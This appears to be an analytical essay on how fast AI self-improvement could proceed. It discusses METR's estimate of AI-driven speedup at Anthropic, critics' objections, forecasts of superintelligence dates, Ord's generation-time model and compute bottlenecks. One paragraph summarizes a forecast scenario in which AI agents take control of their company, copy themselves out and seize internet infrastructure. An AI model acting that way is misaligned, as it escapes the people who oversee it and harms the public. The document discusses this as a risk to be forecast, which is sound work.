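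Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August, Brinsa reports, the company said publicly that AI had increased research speed significantly but had not yet doubled it. Its central estimate in the private version was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Whether the figure reaches two matters to the company because a doubling caused by AI is a threshold in its safety policy. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

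### Why researchers may be ten times faster and the company only twice

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculated why the figure need not conflict with a doubling for the whole company.

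A model's ability depends on both the amount of training computation and the quality of the algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four while training computation still contributes one, the algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. Researchers find better algorithms by testing ideas, which takes both labour and chips for experiments. In the simplest model the two count equally:

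rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment computation)

Cotra allowed for algorithmic progress becoming two to three times faster, which would take four to nine times as much labour if the supply of chips for experiments kept to its old trend. She then raised the estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and the remaining ones take more work.

She described the result as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside, which makes the company sound like one of Shulman's emulated laboratories.

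Karthik Tadepalli objects to the assumption about chips. If AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong reason to give them more computing power as well, since otherwise their ideas would wait in a queue. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

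If both inputs triple, progress also triples, and researchers need to be only three times as productive, not nine. By this formula, labour then accounts for 55% of the gain and computation for 45%. Dividing the 80% that METR attributed to AI in the same proportions gives about 44% to AI and 36% to the extra chips, with the remaining 20% due to other causes. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half, but on these figures so is the share of computing power.

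METR's finding about training computation does not refute his argument, because a company can give more chips to experiments without making its large training runs grow any faster. But his argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, and chips are scarce, so the company may not have been able to expand its experiments threefold. If it could not, AI deserves more of the credit and Cotra's higher estimate of the labour gain is closer to the truth. Monthly records of how many chips Anthropic used for experiments would do much to settle the question.

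The two also divide the credit differently. If Anthropic bought chips because its models had made researchers faster, the chips could fairly count as part of the feedback from AI. Tadepalli counts them separately because he is thinking about regulation, and a government that wanted to slow the process could limit research computation. This also helps with forecasting, because a company can't copy a data centre in minutes, unlike a model.

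### Whether anything new happened in October 2025

Others accept that Anthropic's models improved faster but doubt that the models caused the speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the same kind of index roughly doubled in pace in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's progress did not speed up this way in 2024, but it did a year later, by about the same factor. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic's speedup may come from the same advance in training, made later.

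This fits the published scores well and agrees with METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. METR thinks AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but its reasons are among the redacted evidence, so nostalgebraist could not examine them. The two explanations predict different trends for 2027. A better training method would give Anthropic a steeper line that stays straight, while models that increasingly speed up the development of their successors should make the line bend upward again.

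Another possibility is a single jump. The Mythos models are larger than the Opus models that came before them, and a company can train an unusually large model only once before that size becomes normal. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one, also matched the data well. METR's evidence counts against a jump with no lasting change afterwards. The unreleased models were important here because it was easier to argue that Mythos was a one-off using public models alone.

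*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimizes its models more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would make their scores higher than those from independent testing by Epoch AI. It mentions that the writer Ramez Naam used Claude Opus to try to put the Mythos score on a common scale. The objection would apply to METR's main figure if the tuning had become heavier since October 2025. Constant tuning would raise the whole trend line without making it steeper.

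Before METR's study, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he would expect powerful AI much sooner if Anthropic's models were already as useful to the company as having every employee work four hours for each hour that passed. He thought this very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people found METR's result surprising.

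### A denial written just before the data

A year earlier, El Louadi (2025) could still argue in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November, that no system had ever shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. El Louadi wrote that gains in experiments had levelled off after a cycle or two, that people had devised every major new architecture between 2023 and 2025, and that progress had stayed on the same trend.

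METR's analysis finds that the trend changed in October 2025. El Louadi could not have seen this, because his data for that year stopped at the third quarter, and later figures on automated research have made his claim that models contribute nothing to their own development out of date. His remark about autonomy has held up better, since people were still necessary for the most important parts of training at Anthropic as of October 2026. But while Yudkowsky's seed AI requires autonomy, a company can use its models to help build the next ones without it. El Louadi was looking for Good's explosion in the form of a machine that redesigns itself, and the absence of such a machine was little evidence of how quickly people and models might progress together.

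Tadepalli also argued that a working loop should make each improvement cheaper, but spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year. Over the same period, the annual gain on MMLU, an exam that covers many subjects, had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6. The exam is a poor measure because scores cannot go above 100%, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit. His point about cost is harder to dismiss. METR estimated how fast Anthropic improved its models, but not how much each improvement cost. If Tadepalli is right, part of that speed came from using more chips.

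### Christiano, from world output to one year

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was for years the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

This definition is based on speed and doesn't mention how AI works, but it doesn't match the usual meaning of a soft takeoff. It sets the order of two events without limiting what follows them. Output could double in four years, then in one year, then in a month. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in three weeks near the end of that sequence, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's measure but hard by Vinge's or Bostrom's.

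Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in 2021. Christiano expected many companies to compete to profit from AI, so a slightly worse system would already have changed the economy a good deal before any system transformed it. Yudkowsky thought earlier systems might have little economic effect until one passed a threshold of general ability. They disagreed about how smoothly AI's effect on the economy would grow, and neither argument depended on a program that edits its own source code.

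Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction they disagreed on that would soon be settled. One candidate was whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Models reached that standard in July 2025, which is slight evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, since he had considered the result only about twice as likely as Christiano had.

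By November 2026, Christiano expected very rapid progress. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, the page for an interview with him, reports his view that without a deliberate slowdown there is a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarizes the scenario, in which agents inside an AI company gain control of the company, copy themselves out, and take over the internet's infrastructure with billions of copies. The AIs get their abilities from training during an intelligence explosion, much of it perhaps inside a single data centre. They are the company's products and also do its research, but the scenario doesn't require any of them to understand its own weights.

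Christiano's forecast is hard to reconcile with the outcome he expected in 2018. World output grows by about 3% a year, and it would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived by November 2027 and output then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling could have come first, and the takeoff would be fast by his definition. But he gives this path only a 1 in 3 chance, and a superintelligence might overthrow a government without doubling the economy. He also wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research, so he is describing what he thinks would happen if none of them did.

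### Dates and durations in current forecasts

Most of the forecasts after METR's study predict dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put Anthropic five months ahead of their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, again assuming no substantial slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss all its human ones than have the world's best human team and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had previously given a 50% chance that it would come before 2029.

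| Forecast | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, by simple extrapolation | Superintelligence | Within a year of November 2026 |
| Christiano, 1 in 3 chance | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Within a year of November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |
| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Near-full automation of research at Anthropic | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
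| GovAI | Years of AI progress compressed by automated research | "Months or less" |
| Greenblatt, on brain-like AI | Length of the takeoff | Six months to a few years |

The date superintelligence arrives does not determine how long the takeoff lasted. If it arrives in October 2027, the takeoff might have begun with the models of 2026 and lasted a year, or begun in September 2027 and lasted three weeks. Models' abilities are so uneven that people who agree about every event in between could still disagree about when the takeoff started.

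Of these forecasts, only GovAI's wording allows for a period as short as weeks. GovAI's reasoning resembles Shulman's argument about emulations. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and a company that automated their work could run enough copies of a model to add the equivalent of millions more researchers. Those automated researchers would then improve the software that all the copies run on. Like Shulman's engineers, they need to be good at AI research, and they can do it by training successors. Greenblatt gave the only explicit probability for a shorter period, about 3% for a small team reaching superintelligence in under two weeks with a different kind of AI from today's.

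To fit two years of progress at Anthropic's pre-October 2025 rate into two months, a company would have to go 12 times as fast, and to fit it into two weeks, 52 times as fast. METR's estimate for October 2026 is about twice that rate, and METR said it would not be surprised by a rate as high as three times. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR examined.

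## How long one round of improvement takes: the link between design and speed

A company that needs three months to train a model cannot produce ten successive models in two weeks, however good its automated researchers are. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, calls the length of one improvement loop the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that researchers have neglected this quantity, although it determines which kinds of explosive growth are possible.

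A program's design affects speed mainly through generation time, because it determines what has to happen before an improvement takes effect. An edit to a scaffold works almost at once, but an edit to training code has no effect until the next training run, and a new chip design has none until a factory makes the chip. Design can also affect the size of the gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved more when it edited itself than when a fixed editor made the changes.

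### Steps instead of a smooth curve

The equation dA/dt = k·A^r treats feedback as instant, so that any gain in ability speeds up progress from that moment on. Ord replaces it with a series of steps:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Here A_n is the AI's ability after n rounds, and f(A_n) is what the next round adds. He compares this to the howl of a microphone near a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. People hear a smooth rise because the steps are short, but a step in AI development may last months.

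Suppose r = 2 and k = 0.7 per year. With instant feedback, ability becomes infinite after about 17 months. Now suppose the AI works in three-month rounds, each of which adds 0.175·A² (a quarter of a year's progress at the rate set when the round began). After 17 months it has finished five rounds, and its ability has just over tripled. Its ability passes a thousand times the starting level at the end of the tenth round, at 30 months.

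If every round takes the same time, ability cannot become infinite by a particular date, because only a finite number of rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if the rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum length. Growth can still be faster than exponential, as in the three-month example.

Ord's Singularity Theorem gives the exact requirement. If T_n is the length of the nth round and ΔA_n is its gain, ability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if

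T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite, and ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … grows without limit.

Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the rounds last six months, three months, six weeks and so on, halving each time, infinitely many fit into one year, so adding just one unit of ability per round makes ability grow without limit within that year. If they last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, and no gain per round, however large, can produce unlimited ability in a finite time. The rounds in Yudkowsky's Moore's law example halve in length, and the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had described a similar example in 1985.

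Companies don't work in separate rounds, since they keep running experiments while a model trains. Ord accounts for this with a delay equation, dA/dt = f(A(t − T)), in which the rate of progress depends on the AI's ability a time T earlier. Progress is then continuous, but a fixed delay still rules out infinite growth in finite time.

### Ten doublings on different clocks

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. For a hard takeoff, the more useful question is how long a large but finite gain takes. If ability doubles in every round, ten rounds multiply it by about a thousand.

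| Length of each round | Time for ten rounds |
|---|---|
| One hour | 10 hours |
| 1.4 days | 2 weeks |
| Three months | 30 months |
| Three months at first, then 20% shorter each time | about 13 months |

In the last row, infinitely many rounds would take only 15 months in total, so growth meets both of Ord's conditions, but the thousandfold gain still takes more than a year. Now suppose the nth round takes three months divided by n. Ability would never reach infinity in a finite time, but the first ten rounds would take less than nine months. Knowing whether the total is finite therefore doesn't help much in judging whether a takeoff could last only weeks.

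Whether a takeoff is hard also depends on where human level falls in the series. If each round is 20% shorter than the one before, the seventeenth lasts about two and a half days, and rounds seventeen through twenty-six together take less than two weeks. An AI that reached human level just before the seventeenth round could have a hard takeoff. But its ability would already have doubled sixteen times, and the twenty-sixth round would have to take only about eight hours.

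These limits apply to compounding, in which the gains from one round speed up the next. They don't limit what a single round can gain. To multiply ability by a thousand in three weeks, an AI could combine long rounds with large gains or short rounds with small ones:

| Rounds in three weeks | Gain needed in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 3 (a week each) | 10 times |
| 21 (a day each) | 39% |
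| 504 (an hour each) | 1.4% |

Steven Byrnes's forecast belongs near the top of this table because a two-week training run leaves time for only one or two rounds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev 2026) models another case, in which a gain in AI ability takes half a year to make research more productive. In the fastest scenario, AI still goes from Burtsev's threshold for broad competence to his threshold for superintelligence in 0.45 years. All the feedback during that time comes from systems that had not reached the threshold for broad competence. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not to make a forecast, but in the model a long delay does not by itself prevent a fast passage between the thresholds.

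His model also limits repeated amplification. If each gain leads to R times as much further gain after a delay τ, its growth rate cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, however much research a company does. With R = 2 and a delay of half a year, ten doublings by this route take at least five years.

Known gains from single improvements are often small. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that discovered algorithms which cut the training time of language models by 1%. If every round saved another 1%, it would take 687 rounds to reduce training time to a thousandth of its original length. Those rounds would take 29 days at one hour each, or more than 170 years at three months each. The longer figure is not a realistic forecast, because a company can combine many such savings in one training run.

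In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress can keep accelerating without extra staff or chips only if each additional point of ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think it has been rising. Reaching 15% would not by itself make a takeoff hard, because a takeoff that accelerates from one three-month round to the next can still take years.

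### Why the shortest loops may run out first

Ord's examples of improvement loops range from seconds to decades. An AI can redesign its scaffold in seconds. A better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, takes months to take effect. A successor to the machines that print the finest patterns on chips might take decades.

He expects the shortest loops to run out of gains first, because each covers only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold may find some improvements, but the model inside stays the same, as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A new model can make further scaffold improvements possible, but then the long loop sets the overall pace.

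Ord's reason applies much less to the seed AI that Yudkowsky planned. Nearly all of that program's abilities were supposed to be in code it could read and edit, so a short loop could change the whole mind. This is the best argument for a link between the design and a hard takeoff. In a large language model, a short loop can change the scaffold but not the weights. A seed AI would still have to test its edits, and testing whether it had become a better researcher might take weeks even if the edit took a second.

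Relying on people for decisions can also keep a round long. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models work in which a person has to make some of the decisions and check the results. In this model, better AI reduces the human effort, but that effort stays proportional to the size of the task as long as any of those decisions are left to people. Suppose people spend nine days of a three-month round choosing experiments and judging results. If AI did everything else instantly, a round would still take nine days, and only two rounds would fit into three weeks. A seed AI that needed no human intervention would avoid this delay, and so would a company that let its models make the decisions.

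Toby Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he considers the possibility credible (80,000 Hours, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). One of his reasons is that coding may not be the bottleneck in research, since someone also has to choose experiments and notice conceptual problems.

He finds it plausible that AI would first improve at the pace of human research. Automation would then shorten the rounds, and growth would accelerate. Once the rounds couldn't get shorter, growth would settle into a faster but steady exponential, and eventually ability would level off. *From AGI to ASI* similarly says that friction usually turns such growth into an S-shaped curve long before it nears infinity.

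A steady pace could still be very fast. If AI research went ten times as fast as people alone could manage, a year would bring a decade of progress. Ord considers such a speedup dangerous even without further acceleration. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### Making training runs shorter

Large training runs are the main obstacle to short rounds for today's AI. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that these runs would delay an explosion but probably not prevent one. In their scenario, AI can do all AI research and keeps speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips. A company can use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. For example, if new algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, the company can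 cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model.

If each run takes a fraction k of the time of the one before, and the first takes T_1, then endless runs take

T_1 / (1 − k)

If the first run takes two months, an endless series of runs takes 20 months in total when each is 10% shorter than the last, and eight months when each is 25% shorter. For the whole series to fit into three weeks with the same 25% reduction, the first run would have to take about five days. Eth and Davidson also acknowledge that efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve models, so a company might be unable to keep shortening its runs and still improve its models fast enough for progress to accelerate.

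*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses a simple model to estimate how much retraining would slow progress. The model covers the period from when AI has automated AI research to when its ability becomes infinite. With middling assumptions, this takes about five months if improvements apply instantly, and about 16 months if the company has to retrain its models and the first training run takes 100 days. With the most aggressive assumptions, it takes 1.3 months without retraining and 4.6 months with it, or 3.2 months if the first run takes only 30 days.

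None of the times with retraining is short enough for a hard takeoff. But they cover the whole climb to infinity, and only part of that climb need count as the takeoff. The model also leaves out better scaffolds and more efficient ways to run a finished AI. Forethought thinks these could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch. If so, the outcome would depend on whether the short loops stop producing gains, as Ord expects.

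Training data is another source of delay, since AI beyond human level can't rely on people to write better examples for it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that AI would have to produce this data itself, which would slow an explosion but not stop it.

### Whether experiments need more chips

Automated researchers may think of ideas in seconds and then wait weeks for enough chips to test them. Eth and Davidson argue that there are several ways to ease this bottleneck. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Careful researchers can find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it once the result is clear. They can also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Eth and Davidson put the chance of an intelligence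 explosion on fixed hardware between 30% and 60%.

The reply about small models depends on whether small experiments can reveal the best ideas. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. If that continues, researchers limited to small experiments will miss many of the most important improvements.

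Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the question with data on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research computation alike, researchers and chips seemed to be good substitutes for each other. When they counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, extra researchers hardly made up for missing experiments. The data do not clearly favour either model. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training.

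In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought responds to the more pessimistic result. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size. Algorithms kept improving anyway. This is good evidence that progress can continue without such experiments, but it doesn't show that progress could become 50 times as fast.

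The same note estimates how much faster progress could become with unlimited automated researchers and a fixed number of chips. If labour and chips have equal weight, the greatest possible speedup is

2^(1/|ρ|)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how poorly labour substitutes for chips. An estimate for US manufacturing is ρ = −0.4, which gives a maximum speedup of about six. With ρ = −0.2 it is 32, and with ρ = −0.15 it is about 100. The 52-fold speedup that would fit two years of progress into two weeks requires a ρ between about −0.175 and zero. Forethought's preferred range is −0.2 to zero, but it bases this largely on conversations with AI researchers and on reasoning about what unlimited labour could do. Economists' estimates mostly come from changes in labour and capital of about a factor of two, so they are weak evidence about a company with a million times as many researchers.

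### The cases side by side

Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine had short rounds of improvement, but their gains were too small or too narrow for a takeoff. The Gödel machine can rewrite all of its own code, but its rounds may be extremely long. AlphaGo Zero had short rounds even though it never edited its own code.

Self-rewriting is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for short rounds, and short rounds lead to a hard takeoff only if the gains continue. The table omits Vinge's amplified human thinkers and the cells in "Blood Music" because neither is described in enough detail to estimate how long a round takes.

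| Case | Design | Length of a round | Gain per round | Speed observed or expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's seed AI | Understands and rewrites all its code | Not specified | Assumed large enough to lead to more gains | Hours to weeks in his 2001 forecast; no estimate by 2002 |
| Eurisko | Rules that change rules | About a day, including Lenat's corrections | Useful at first, then rare | No takeoff |
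| Gödel machine | Rewrites any part after a proof | As long as the proof takes | Positive, but of unknown size | Could be anything, including no change |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Rewrites its scaffold around a fixed model | About four hours | Under 0.4 points on average on SWE-bench | From 20% to 50% in two weeks; no takeoff |
| SEAL | Writes its own training material | About six hours | A few points, soon levelling off in one test | No takeoff |
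| Shulman's emulated engineers | Improve the software that runs them | Possibly hours at 1,000 times human speed | Unknown | Possibly weeks, with a large hardware overhang |
| Hanson's emulation economy | Copied workers, factories and markets | Months to years for new factories | Spread over many small improvements | Less than a decade |
| AlphaGo Zero | Fixed code, learned weights | Minutes | Small, but continued far past human level | Three days, in Go only |
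| Byrnes's brain-like AI | Short learning algorithm, learned knowledge | A couple of weeks for a training run | Possibly the whole passage in one or two runs | Up to two years from seeming irrelevant; perhaps a week |
| AI companies in 2026 | People and models build the next model | Hours for a scaffold, months for a large training run | Not measured for a full round | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, by METR's estimate |
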